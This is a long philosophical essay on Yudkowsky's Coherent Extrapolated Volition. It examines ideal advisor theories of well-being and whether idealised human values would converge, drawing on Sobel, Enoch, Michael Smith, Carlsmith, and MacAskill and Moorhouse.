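To tell Fred which life would be best for him, an ideal advisor has to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel finds it hard to see how anyone could know this, and gives the example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody, but after a few of them you are no longer that person. Sobel recalls that he, Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb all criticised full information theories because they did not see how to give one person an accurate forecast of every option.

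Giving Fred amnesia between lives may not solve the problem. He would live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all his memories back at the end, but Sobel argued in 1994 that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. If Fred had been a monk and then a gambler, he would remember the quiet of the monastery as someone who also knows the excitement of gambling, which the monk never did. He may no longer be able to judge the monk's life as it was. Sobel also worried that the process could drive Fred insane. You could insist on an advisor who stays sane, but perhaps any mind similar enough to Fred's to speak for him would break down.

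His other objections to ideal advisors would apply even if amnesia worked. Fred's outlook changes over time, so there is an improved Fred for each moment of his life. These improved Freds may give conflicting advice, and it seems arbitrary to choose one by its date. An improved Fred who has known far better lives may also decide that the actual Fred would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of his own life after a severe brain injury. The contrast with those better lives could keep the improved Fred from seeing that the actual Fred's life is still well worth living.

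crazy88 and the co-author answer with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI models many versions of Fred, starting from different ages and following different paths, and gives some of them seats. They then vote and make trades with one another. No member has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia, and Fred has a procedure for dealing with conflicting advice. The two are open about what remains. Each member may misjudge the lives it has not lived. If most of the paths drive Fred mad, a random selection could produce a parliament of madmen. The models might also be detailed enough to count as people, to whom the AI would owe something. They are less sure that a parliament helps with the worry about being better off dead.

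That worry seems the easiest of the four to reduce. An advisor with full information would know how Fred's life feels to Fred, as well as how it compares with something better. And an advisor who had experienced something better would more naturally advise Fred to work towards it than to die.

The conflicting voices are harder to deal with, because a parliament needs a voting rule. Suppose three versions of Fred have seats. The farmer ranks farming first, then the sea, then teaching. The sailor ranks the sea first, then teaching, then farming. The teacher ranks teaching first, then farming, then the sea. Farming beats the sea, the sea beats teaching, and teaching beats farming, each by two votes to one. If the parliament first votes on farming against the sea, and then puts the winner against teaching, Fred becomes a teacher. If it starts with the sea against teaching, and then puts the winner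 against farming, he becomes a farmer. The order of the votes determines what Fred becomes, just as the order of the lessons did for Anders.

Trading could break the deadlock if the sailor cared far more than the others, but the AI would then need to compare how strongly the three of them care. crazy88 and the co-author observe that this is the familiar problem of comparing different people's welfare, arising within one person.

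The parliament works much better for modest questions. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to settle for what is good enough, and to give civilisation emergency first aid without deciding everyone's future. An AI deciding whether to cure Fred's malaria doesn't have to compare life in the monastery with life at the card table, because the farmer, the sailor and the teacher would all vote for the cure. So the objections about comparing lives count most heavily against the claim that Fred has one best life, which CEV may not need. They don't show that he has no volition at all.

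### Who judges what is wiser?

The AI must also decide which changes to Fred are improvements. An improved Fred can't settle this at the outset, because somebody has to define "improved" before he exists.

Yudkowsky answered the "flongy" problem by repeating the question without assuming the answer. Let s₁ be what Fred would mean by "wise" if he knew more and thought faster, and let s₂ be the standard he would choose after becoming wiser by s₁. If F is the step from one standard to the next, then sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ). The process may reach a steady state, which is a standard that F leaves unchanged. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your present self.

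This is better than defining wisdom as any standard that a person made wiser by it would approve of, or s = F(s). Far too many standards pass that test, and starting from Fred's own mind excludes many of them. Suppose a sect teaches that wisdom means believing whatever its founder said. If you made Fred wiser by this standard, he would agree that the standard was right. But nothing in Fred's current mind has to lead him to the sect, so a process that starts there may never reach the sect's standard.

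But the process may not settle. Suppose Fred always comes to admire boldness when he is cautious, and caution when he is bold. His standards would alternate forever, and the answer would depend on whether the AI stopped after an odd or an even number of rounds. The process may also settle too soon. If Fred adopts a standard that rules out further questions about wisdom, the process will stop there whether or not the standard is a good one.

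Yudkowsky's first step gives some protection against dogma, because Fred learns and thinks more before anyone asks him about wisdom. The AI could also keep adding knowledge in later rounds, whether or not Fred's current standard favours it, but that would assume that knowledge improves people, which some people would reject. Someone who believes that certain books corrupt their readers would object to an extrapolation that made him read them. If he read them and was then glad he had, that would be what he had predicted. Iteration therefore avoids a circular definition, but people still have to accept the first step.

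### Why would the improved self have authority?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) contains a more basic objection, which Sobel summarises using Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to check the battery, since the watch would be right even as it ran down.

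Enoch argues that ideal advisor theorists are in the second position. They think Fred's wants make things good for him, rather than merely helping him find out what is good. If so, it is hard to see why they should replace his actual wants with those of somebody better informed. They could say the improved wants give more plausible answers, but Enoch thinks a theory needs a further reason in its favour. They could also point out that we trust people more when they can fully imagine what they are choosing. Enoch replies that we do this because we already believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value for them to get right. He allows that a theorist who openly set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value would be better placed.

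Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, despite his many objections to them. His answer to Enoch is that we improve a person's information to give them an accurate view of the option. If you wanted to know which ice cream you like best, you might clean your palate between flavours, make sure you were equally hungry each time and change the order in which you tried them. You would do this to make sure you had really tasted each flavour, and you could do it without any idea of which one you ought to prefer.

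So the facts that the improved Fred has to get right are about what his options would be like, not about which one is good. If he wants something only because he has a false picture of it, in a sense he doesn't want the thing itself. Sobel also denies that the better-informed wants are foreign to Fred. In an unfamiliar town, most of us ask the locals where to eat, and we don't feel they are imposing alien desires on us. Our actual wants can be more foreign to us than our better-informed ones, since they include cravings we would like to lose.

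This seems a convincing answer to Enoch, but it doesn't support all of CEV. It justifies "knew more", and to some extent "thought faster", because both can help Fred see his options accurately. It doesn't obviously justify changing his character. The Fred who wanted to kill Steve would need to know more about Steve, and about his own motives, to have an accurate view of the killing. Weakening his hatred is a further change, because he could see Steve accurately and still hate him.

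The natural defence of that step is that Fred wants to be rid of the hatred, but this sets one desire against another. Sobel mentions the philosopher Michael Smith's related complaint that people who base reasons on desires have no ground for preferring a desire about desires to whichever desire is stronger. One could answer that Fred's wish is part of a settled view of how to live, while his hatred concerns only Steve, but not every wish about oneself is part of such a view.

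The ice cream test also applies to Anders. The taster changes the order of the flavours because toothpaste might spoil the first one. If chocolate wins in every order, we can be confident that she prefers it. If the winner changes with the order, and neither toothpaste nor anything else that spoils the taste explains the change, we should conclude that she has no favourite. Similarly, when both versions of Anders see the ban and its effects accurately and still disagree, Sobel's defence gives us no reason to follow one over the other.

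Yudkowsky says that CEV would have no moral authority and would only be a useful thing that people had built, so he would have no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. But an AI that acts on Fred's extrapolated wishes gives them power over his life, whatever he continues to believe. Fred could reasonably ask why the AI should follow those wishes rather than the ones he has.

### Choosing which self to heed

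Suppose an AI could introduce Anders to both of his idealised selves. Both are well informed and can explain how they developed from the man Anders is today. If Anders asks which of them is really him, there may be no answer, because nothing in his present mind favours one path over the other.

He could still choose. On this view, some of his decisions would help make him one sort of person, rather than reveal which sort he already was. Idealisation leaves room for such decisions, because even a perfectly informed person would have to make some. If an ideal Fred, who knows everything relevant, asks himself what he should want, the answer "whatever I would want if I knew everything relevant" doesn't help him, because he already knows it. At some point he has to stop consulting himself and decide.

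Yudkowsky comes close to saying this about his own values. He is willing to call right whatever he would conclude under the four conditions, but he can't say what that is and has to keep working on the question. He thinks it unlikely that this work will lead to a single grand theory. If there isn't one, he says, people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

If Anders may choose, what an improved version of him would want is advice, which can be very good without being binding. Suppose he learned that after enough study and argument he would become cruel and be glad of it. He could treat this as a reason to distrust that course of study, rather than as evidence that cruelty had been his true value all along.

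This risks bringing back the ignorance that idealisation was meant to remove. Fred shouldn't insist on box A just because he is free to choose his own values. If every plausible version of a better-informed Fred would take box B, he has an excellent reason to listen to them. The case for letting him choose is strongest when those versions disagree, because then he isn't overruling a verdict they all share.

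An AI could leave such choices to the person, as Yudkowsky wants it to do when humanity's future course is unpredictable. This wouldn't make the AI neutral, because it would have to choose how to describe the two idealised selves to Anders. It could truthfully describe one of them as the man who stood up for the victims or as the man who drove four hundred families out of the market. The AI would need some standard for presenting the choice fairly, and Anders might also disagree with himself about which standard is fair.

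We might also accept that one person has several acceptable endpoints. Yudkowsky accepts this for CEV as a whole, and adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also alter the future. It probably could, but someone who chooses the order of Anders's lessons, unlike the bird, might have a preference about what he ends up wanting. So it matters who makes that choice, even if every endpoint is acceptable.

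If we accept several endpoints, Anders still has a volition wherever they agree. Both of his idealised selves want the robbers caught and the stolen goods returned, and neither wants to burn down the villages on the far bank. An AI could act on those wishes without knowing which self he would become. But the two selves disagree about the ban, so the AI could not honestly say that he wants it or that he doesn't.

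How much this leaves depends on which extrapolations we admit. Anders's endpoints will probably share a great deal if we vary only the order in which he learns a few facts, but they may share almost nothing if we admit every version of him that approves of itself, including one who has joined the sect. Either way, his volition would give definite answers to only some questions.

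## Why might different people's extrapolated values agree?

Fred's and Steve's volitions may conflict even if each is definite, and Yudkowsky wrote that CEV doesn't force them to cohere. But he saw reasons to expect idealised people to agree more than actual people do. Many disagreements rest on errors that the conditions would remove, and he thought that goodwill adds up across people while hatred cancels out.

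### Disagreements that rest on mistakes

The argument about errors is short:

1. People often disagree because of errors, impulses they would disown, or wishes they would rather leave out.
2. The idealisation conditions remove these causes.
3. So idealised people would disagree less.

These errors can go deeper than a wrong guess about a box. In Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. Bob may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, or he may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the arguments. In each case Bob is wrong about what his own values imply, and he could discover this without adopting any of Sally's.

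However, the conclusion only follows if errors cause more disagreement than they conceal. Suppose Fred and Steve both support their village's yearly sacrifice of a goat to the river because they think it prevents floods. When they learn that it doesn't, Fred wants to stop killing goats, but Steve wants to continue because he would miss the feast. Their shared error had concealed this disagreement. Knowledge may well unite people who already want the same thing, like the parents who disagreed about the fence, but it's less clear that it does so in general.

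The argument also gives no reason to expect extrapolation to resolve disagreements that don't depend on an error. Bob and Sally might agree on every fact about fetuses and consciousness, hear all the same arguments, and still disagree about how much a fetus's life matters compared with a woman's freedom.

Yudkowsky thinks it is extreme to claim that two people have nothing to argue about because different processes drive them, and that we should save that claim for something like a machine that only wants paperclips. He thinks even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, when fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky concedes that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. A commenter asks how Yudkowsky knows that most moral disagreements come from missing information, poor reasoning or some defect, and whether he would tell a gay person that,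 fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation.

Treating Sally as someone you could persuade, or who could persuade you, is a good policy because people give up on arguments too early. But you could follow it without any evidence about how those arguments would end.

### Does hatred cancel out?

Yudkowsky's other argument concerns what happens when the AI puts many people's wishes together. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, he writes, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser. As premises and a conclusion:

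1. People who hate usually hate a particular group, whose members hate them back, so their wishes cancel.
2. People with goodwill towards everyone want compatible things, so their wishes add up.
3. So goodwill will decide the total, even if many people feel more hatred than goodwill.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. A hundred people are split into two groups of fifty. Each person values the welfare of their own group at 1 and the welfare of the other group at −1, so the total for each group is 50 − 50 = 0. If everyone also has a faint goodwill towards all human beings, worth 0.1, each group's total becomes 50 × 1.1 − 50 × 0.9 = 10, so their combined values favour the welfare of both groups.

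But the result depends on the groups being the same size. If one has ninety members and the other has ten, the larger group's total is 90 × 1.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 90, while the smaller group's is 10 × 1.1 − 90 × 0.9 = −70. The hatreds no longer cancel, and they would cancel even less if the minority hated nobody but everyone else hated them. Yudkowsky's examples all involve pairs of enemies, which makes the first premise seem more plausible than it is.

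CEV would not simply add up wishes like this. Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and he says a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. A minority of 10% could therefore probably block a plan to harm them if the other 90% hated them only half-heartedly. But people can also hate with conviction. Most of those people might wish to be rid of their hatred, as Fred does, in which case the extrapolation would weaken it. There would then be little hatred left to cancel, and the agreement would come from the change in their character.

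The second premise has problems too. A missionary and a neighbour may both love everyone and agree that people should flourish, but disagree about whether to convert people or leave them in peace.

Indifferent people could also outvote those with goodwill. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The rest might then approve a rule letting anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. The rule wouldn't disadvantage anyone who voted for it, and they wouldn't have to hate the victims to support it. He calls this a "real possibility", though he thinks it more likely that most people have some wish to be better.

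### Do shared brains mean shared values?

People might also agree because they are biologically very similar. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) explains why we should expect this. A complex adaptation, such as a bird's wing or the brain circuits behind an emotion, needs many genes that work together. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of the population. The chance that an individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

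Natural selection can hardly build anything this way. Each gene would occur with the other five in only one carrier in 100,000, so it would almost never help. But if each of the other five were present in 99% of the population, the sixth gene would occur with all of them in about 95% of its carriers (0.99⁵), and could spread quickly. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve gene by gene, each new gene relying on others that almost everybody already has. And because sexual reproduction shuffles genes, two rival designs that relied on different sets of genes would usually get mixed up in the offspring. Individuals may therefore differ in small ways, as when one bird has slightly smoother feathers than another, but they share complex adaptations such as wings.

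According to the essay, we should expect all human beings to have the same basic mental equipment, except for differences between the sexes where selection pushes them in opposite directions. It notes that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, had already defended a universal human nature on evolutionary grounds, while accepting that every individual has a unique combination of genes.

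To get from here to shared values, we need a longer argument:

1. Complex adaptations are nearly universal among human beings.
2. Moral judgement depends on complex adaptations, such as the capacities for pity and anger.
3. People with the same equipment would make the same judgements if they knew the same facts and thought for long enough.
4. So idealised people would make the same moral judgements.

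The essay argues for the first premise and gives some support to the second, but doesn't assert the third. In the comments, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky denies writing the essay to prepare the way for an objective human morality. Another commenter says that CEV nonetheless seems to rely on psychological unity, because unity suggests that people's desires overlap a lot.

The third premise is the weak one. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some people feel a great deal of it and others hardly any. Variation in temperament is partly heritable, and the genetic argument doesn't rule this out, because a change in how strongly people feel pity doesn't require a new complex adaptation. A few of the essay's commenters go further, pointing out that selection can preserve variation where a trait is advantageous only while it is rare. One of them suspects that this maintains different types of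 personality. Cheats, for example, might prosper as long as most people are honest.

Suppose Ingrid and Omar care only about safety and liberty. Ingrid gives safety a weight of 0.6 and liberty 0.4, and Omar does the reverse. A curfew would add 10 units of safety and take away 10 of liberty. Ingrid scores it at 6 − 4 = 2 and supports it, while Omar scores it at 4 − 6 = −2 and opposes it. Better information might correct their estimates of the curfew's effects, but it wouldn't directly change the weights. If the curfew would add 30 units of safety instead, Ingrid would score it at 18 − 4 = 14 and Omar at 12 − 6 = 6, so both would support it. Small differences in temperament therefore needn't prevent agreement when one side of a trade-off is much larger than the other, but they can lead to disagreement when the two are close. An early commenter on the essay remarks that what all humans have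 in common can't show that one side of a dispute is wrong, since both sides have it.

Ingrid and Omar could disagree even if their weights were identical. Suppose each has a sick child and there is only one dose of medicine. Each wants "my child" to have it. They conflict because they have the same kind of brain and the same kind of love. Neither is mistaken about anything, so knowing more wouldn't help. If they also care about each other's children, they might agree to toss a coin. But that depends on how strongly each cares about fairness when their own child is ill, and one could come to care more than the other.

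### Michael Smith on fully rational desires

The philosopher Michael Smith would say that, in one sense, Ingrid and Omar want the same thing. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he claimed that all fully rational people would converge in their desires. Sobel explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith counts desires as the same if they have the same content from each person's own point of view. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires are the same in Smith's sense. If we both want you to have it, our desires differ, because you want it for yourself and I want it for someone else. So even if Smith is right, two parents whose desires converge in his sense could still fight over the medicine, whereas CEV would need them to agree about who gets it.

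Smith's claim is still important for CEV, because his conditions are close to "knew more" and "thought faster". A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They deliberate correctly, which includes imagining their options properly and trying to make their desires coherent. Smith doesn't require them to reach any particular conclusion, so he can't simply define rational people as those who agree. His argument goes roughly as follows:

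1. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and in the past it has resolved disputes that seemed hopeless.
2. The best explanation is that argument leads people towards moral truths that are far from obvious.
3. When rational people change their beliefs about what is desirable, their desires change to match.
4. So fully rational people would come to have the same desires.

Sobel mainly objects to the second premise. Much historical moral argument contained errors of fact and logic. It often succeeded because its audience was in no position to object, already shared most of the speaker's moral vocabulary and education, or found the speaker persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. Much of it also relied on religious authority, which is a problem for Smith because he largely agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that religious belief held back moral reasoning and that non-religious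 ethics is at a very early stage. If so, most past agreement is weak evidence of where better reasoning would lead.

Sobel asks for cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. He also notes that Smith needs convergence among all possible rational agents, not just those who happen to exist, since otherwise we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. CEV only has to find agreement among actual human beings, who start out much more alike than all possible agents do. But if idealised people agree partly because they have spent decades together learning the same moral vocabulary, their agreement is the kind that Sobel thinks proves little about reason.

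Another difficulty is how much people would have to agree about, since nobody expects rational people all to prefer chocolate ice cream. Smith answers that a taste is part of your circumstances, so everyone could agree that whoever likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. But Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he liked it. He also opposes cruelty, and he doesn't want to be cruel even if he later comes to want it. For full convergence, people would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals. But some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat clothes as a matter of taste.

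Differences of taste needn't cause trouble for CEV, because Fred can have chocolate and Steve vanilla. Differences in ideals are more serious when the ideals concern how other people should live. You can always find something two people both want if you describe it vaguely enough, such as "to live a good life", but Sobel points out that such agreement is not very interesting. It wouldn't help an AI that had to choose between the missionary and the neighbour.

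### Why Smith gave up his original argument

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his original defence of convergence "a failure". He had relied on people reaching reflective equilibrium, a state in which they have adjusted their particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. But the result depends on the views people start with. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who looks for principles that people could justify to one another. Each has a coherent set of beliefs and desires.

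When reasoners fail to converge, Smith would like to say that at least one of them isn't ideal. But he can't test this by asking whether they started from premises that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would converge on. In 1994 he tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define these without assuming which conclusions were correct.

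A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith differently, arguing that we have as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent desires as among fully coherent a priori beliefs. A priori beliefs are those we can justify without observation, such as mathematical beliefs. But the two cases differ, because mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually find a step that one of them will admit is wrong, while Shinger and Shcanlon have already looked for such a step and still disagree.

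Smith's new argument starts from the idea that agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, and that some agents do this better than others. An ideal agent would robustly do what it has most reason to do, meaning that it would still do so if its circumstances were different. An agent can't manage this if it ruins its own later projects, or if another agent ruins them. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would strongly want everyone to have the abilities needed to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would strongly want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities.

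If this works, it gives idealised people something substantial to agree on. But the four conditions don't require the AI to turn Fred into an ideal agent in Smith's sense. Fred could understand what an ideal agent is without wishing to be one, especially if he is powerful enough to stop Steve from interfering with him. Smith would say that Fred's protection is fragile because he might lose his power. This gives Fred a good reason to want Steve to leave him alone, but not obviously a reason to leave Steve alone. Ideal agents would also have to balance helping against not interfering, and people who share two desires can still disagree about which should take priority, as Ingrid and Omar do.

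### Agreement with and without moral facts

Some people expect agreement because they are moral realists, who think moral claims can be true whatever anybody wants. On this view, reflection helps people discover what is right, and those who discover the same truths come to want the same things. But the truths might be hidden even from people who know and think a great deal, and Smith accepts that some forms of realism don't imply convergence. Someone might also learn that cruelty is wrong and not care.

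Yudkowsky allowed for the realist possibility in 2004, writing that if some chain of moral logic were so self-evident that every open-minded human had to follow it, CEV would produce it on the next round. But he thought a single unifying theory "quite unlikely", so his hopes for coherence didn't depend on one.

You can also expect agreement without believing in independent moral facts. People who live together all have to deal with theft, violence and broken promises, and there may be only a few good ways of doing so. Separate societies might therefore arrive at similar rules, just as birds, bats and insects separately evolved wings because wings are a good way to fly. Even towns with different aims, such as building a cathedral or breeding horses, would do well to forbid stealing. Over time, people may also come to value honesty for its own sake and extend it to strangers.

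But common problems explain why people would agree on rules better than they explain why people would agree on the purpose of those rules. The two towns still have different aims. They could agree about theft, and even strike a bargain over the valley between them, without either caring about the other's aims.

We can't easily tell from present-day agreement among humans which explanation is right, because people would share both the moral facts and the problems of living together. But the explanations predict different results as the AI extrapolates further. If people discover moral facts by reflecting, they should agree more as they learn and think more. If their agreement comes from common problems, it might grow for a while and then shrink, because people who had changed so much that nobody could rob or injure them would no longer need the same rules.

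Yudkowsky guesses that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's medium-distance wishes are to converge on it. This is plausible for a flood, which nearly everyone in Fred's village would want to stop, but it gives us less reason to expect the villagers to agree about the goats once the river is safe.

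## Why might they remain different?

Once the river is safe, Fred wants to stop killing goats and Steve wants to keep the feast. Neither still believes anything false about floods. Idealisation can make them agree only if one of them has something else to learn or finds that his own wishes conflict, and it's possible that neither does.

### A torturer who makes no mistakes

Allan Gibbard imagined an extreme case of this, an "ideally coherent" version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. He has no false beliefs, his desires fit together, and he reasons perfectly about how to satisfy them. Sharon Street discusses him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a paper about people with bizarre but consistent values. She thinks that what you have reason to do depends on what follows from your own values, so she accepts that Caligula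 has reason to torture people. On this view, we can condemn him without claiming that he has made a mistake by his own standards.

The four conditions would do little to change Caligula's values. He already knows what his victims feel, since that is what he enjoys. More time and intelligence would help him devise better tortures. He is already the person he wishes he were. Growing up with other people might make him fond of some of them, but this would give him a new value rather than correct an error in his old ones.

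Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, would deny that Caligula is free of error, because she holds that some moral judgements are true from every possible point of view. If she is right, he could discover his mistake by thinking for long enough. But it's hard to say what that mistake would be, because he can readily admit that his victims hate pain as much as he would.

An easier reply is that Caligula is possible but hardly any human resembles him. A man who enjoys humiliating his employees may also love his daughter and want her to admire him, which gives the extrapolation other values to build on. Consistency also rules out more strange values than you might expect. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he books an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a milder one on another day. Suppose his preferences change at midnight,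 as Tuesday begins, and he bitterly regrets the booking. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog reply to Street, reports her point that the man's earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. To be consistent over time, he would have to remain indifferent to the pain during the operation, which few people could do.

This reply makes Caligula himself a small problem for CEV, because a handful of torturers could not produce much coherence. But the argument doesn't depend on such extreme cases. If perfect knowledge and consistency are compatible with living for torture, they are presumably also compatible with more common differences, such as whether someone would miss a feast or cares more about wilderness than about company.

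### Small differences pursued to extremes

Even if the remaining differences were small, people might not be happy with one another's ideal worlds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *An even deeper atheism*, where he asks why an argument people usually make about machines wouldn't also apply to humans.

The argument begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that an AI might have nearly all our values and still create a worthless future because it lacked one. If it had no concept of boredom, it might replay a single perfect experience forever. If it did not care about contact with reality, it might put everybody into machines that gave them pleasant illusions. If it did not care about consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

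Carlsmith finds the nearest thing to a formal argument for this in "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once you optimise for it. Let U be the true measure of how good a world is and V a slightly wrong one. U and V rank familiar options similarly. But a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, full of worlds unlike anything we know, where U and V may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, you can't infer anything about a world's U from the fact that it has the highest possible V. You should then expect that world to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

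The same argument applies if V belongs to a human. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as an AI that wanted only paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who measure welfare by happiness and suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want above all to prevent suffering. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

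The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that moral systems agree about familiar cases because people built them to fit those cases, so under all of them it is right to give to charity and wrong to rob the poor. Their implications differ wildly when you apply them to unfamiliar extremes. In Alexander's caricature, a utilitarian would cover the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious moralist would have us spend all our time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

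Human beings start out much closer to each other than to an AI, but Carlsmith argues that nobody has shown they are close enough to converge. Yudkowsky has argued that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but does not correct its goals in the same way. The same is true of people. Carlsmith therefore calls the claim that people would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

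Carlsmith does not accept the argument's most extreme conclusion, that you should trust nobody except yourself, and not even yourself next year, since a book or a love affair might have changed your values slightly by then. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and that each step of the argument is open to question.

One questionable assumption is that any small difference in values is disastrous. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observed that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather special differences. A toy calculation shows how a small difference can do little harm. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, p, and contact with reality, c. Fred values the result at 0.51p + 0.49c, and Steve values it at 0.49p + 0.51c. Fred's ideal world is all pleasure and Steve's is all contact with reality, so they have nothing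 in common. Yet Steve scores Fred's world at 49 and his own at 51, so he would lose only about 4% of what he could have had.

Now suppose Steve thinks that pleasure is worthless unless it is real, and values a world at p × c. His ideal world divides the resources equally and scores 50 × 50 = 2,500. By the same formula, Fred's world scores 100 × 0 = 0. Differences between people are therefore most dangerous when one person would give up entirely what another considers essential. Some real disagreements look like this, including those about experience machines and worship.

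In a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that its argument would also imply that ordinary population growth is bad for you, because it adds people with different values. You have a tenth as much relative power among eight billion people as you would among 800 million, but you are probably better off, because larger populations invent and specialise more. If the larger world were twenty times as rich, for example, a tenth of the share would buy you twice as much.

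Another reader objected that this describes ordinary life, in which people's concerns overlap and most of them care about each other to some extent. For example, nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. But Carlsmith was asking what would happen if one person could rearrange the whole universe. The objection seems right. Fred benefits from living near a baker whose religion he rejects, but this gives him no reason to want the baker's idealised values to determine what happens to every galaxy.

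An AI guided by CEV would be between these two cases. It would have enormous power, but in the world Yudkowsky sketched it would set only a few background rules. Two people who would hate each other's perfect worlds might both be happy with a rule that nobody ages against their will. Small differences in values would matter much more if humanity's volition were for the AI to make the best possible use of everything.

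### Present agreement as evidence

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that people are close to having the same values, even though almost everyone already values health, wealth and autonomy. They discuss a demanding form of convergence, which they call "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. It would occur if, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power came to understand accurately what makes the future good, and this understanding significantly motivated them to pursue it. By "reasonably good conditions" they mean that nothing major, such as an irreversible early decision, prevents people who want an excellent future from producing one.

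The motivation has to be a desire to do whatever is best, so that a person would change their plans on learning that they had been wrong about what that was. Suppose Alice fights poverty because she cares about poverty, and would carry on if she learned that something else was more important. She does not meet the requirement.

Convergence in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense requires more than CEV does. CEV requires people's extrapolated wishes to agree, but people needn't be right about anything, and none of them has to want the good as such. MacAskill and Moorhouse also require enough agreement to reach a future that achieves most of the value it could, and they think very few futures would. People might fail to converge in this sense and still agree about curing malaria. But several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons for pessimism concern agreement itself, so those reasons apply to CEV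 as well.

People with different values can still agree on the importance of health, wealth and autonomy, because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, some people think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, and others think it consists of getting what you want. Both groups value physical health, though neither values it for its own sake. As technology supplies more of these useful things, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become an unchanging state of bliss with hardly any desires, and the second group would see little point in that.

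People also have practical reasons to conform. Someone with strange moral views may lose friends and trading partners, and outward conformity can eventually change what people believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Idealised people in an AI's model might face no such pressure, so some agreement could disappear.

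A further reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought's essay compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but this doesn't show that they will be close after a hundred miles. If two of them walk in straight lines at 10 degrees to each other, they will be about 1.7 metres apart after ten metres and about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

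The comparison with walkers holds only if nothing draws them together. If they were all climbing the same mountain, they could start miles apart and meet at the top. The comparison therefore shows why the present similarity of people's values is weak evidence that they would stay similar after reflection, but it doesn't show that reflection would drive them apart. We would need to know whether moral arguments tend to lead people to the same conclusions, and people have long disagreed about that.

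Much of the world has turned against slavery and in favour of democracy, but this may not be evidence of such a pull. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we got our values from the same history we are judging, so we will naturally think it went in the right direction. The change might also have depended on who industrialised first or won a war. Even if it was real progress, its causes might not be enough to bring about the rest. For example, oppressed people often won better treatment by organising, protesting and going on strike, which chickens can't do.

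One argument that people's values might remain different covers both the case where moral facts exist and the case where they don't. If they exist, people might find them too strange and demanding to act on. And if believing a moral truth automatically motivated people to act on it, some might deliberately avoid learning it.

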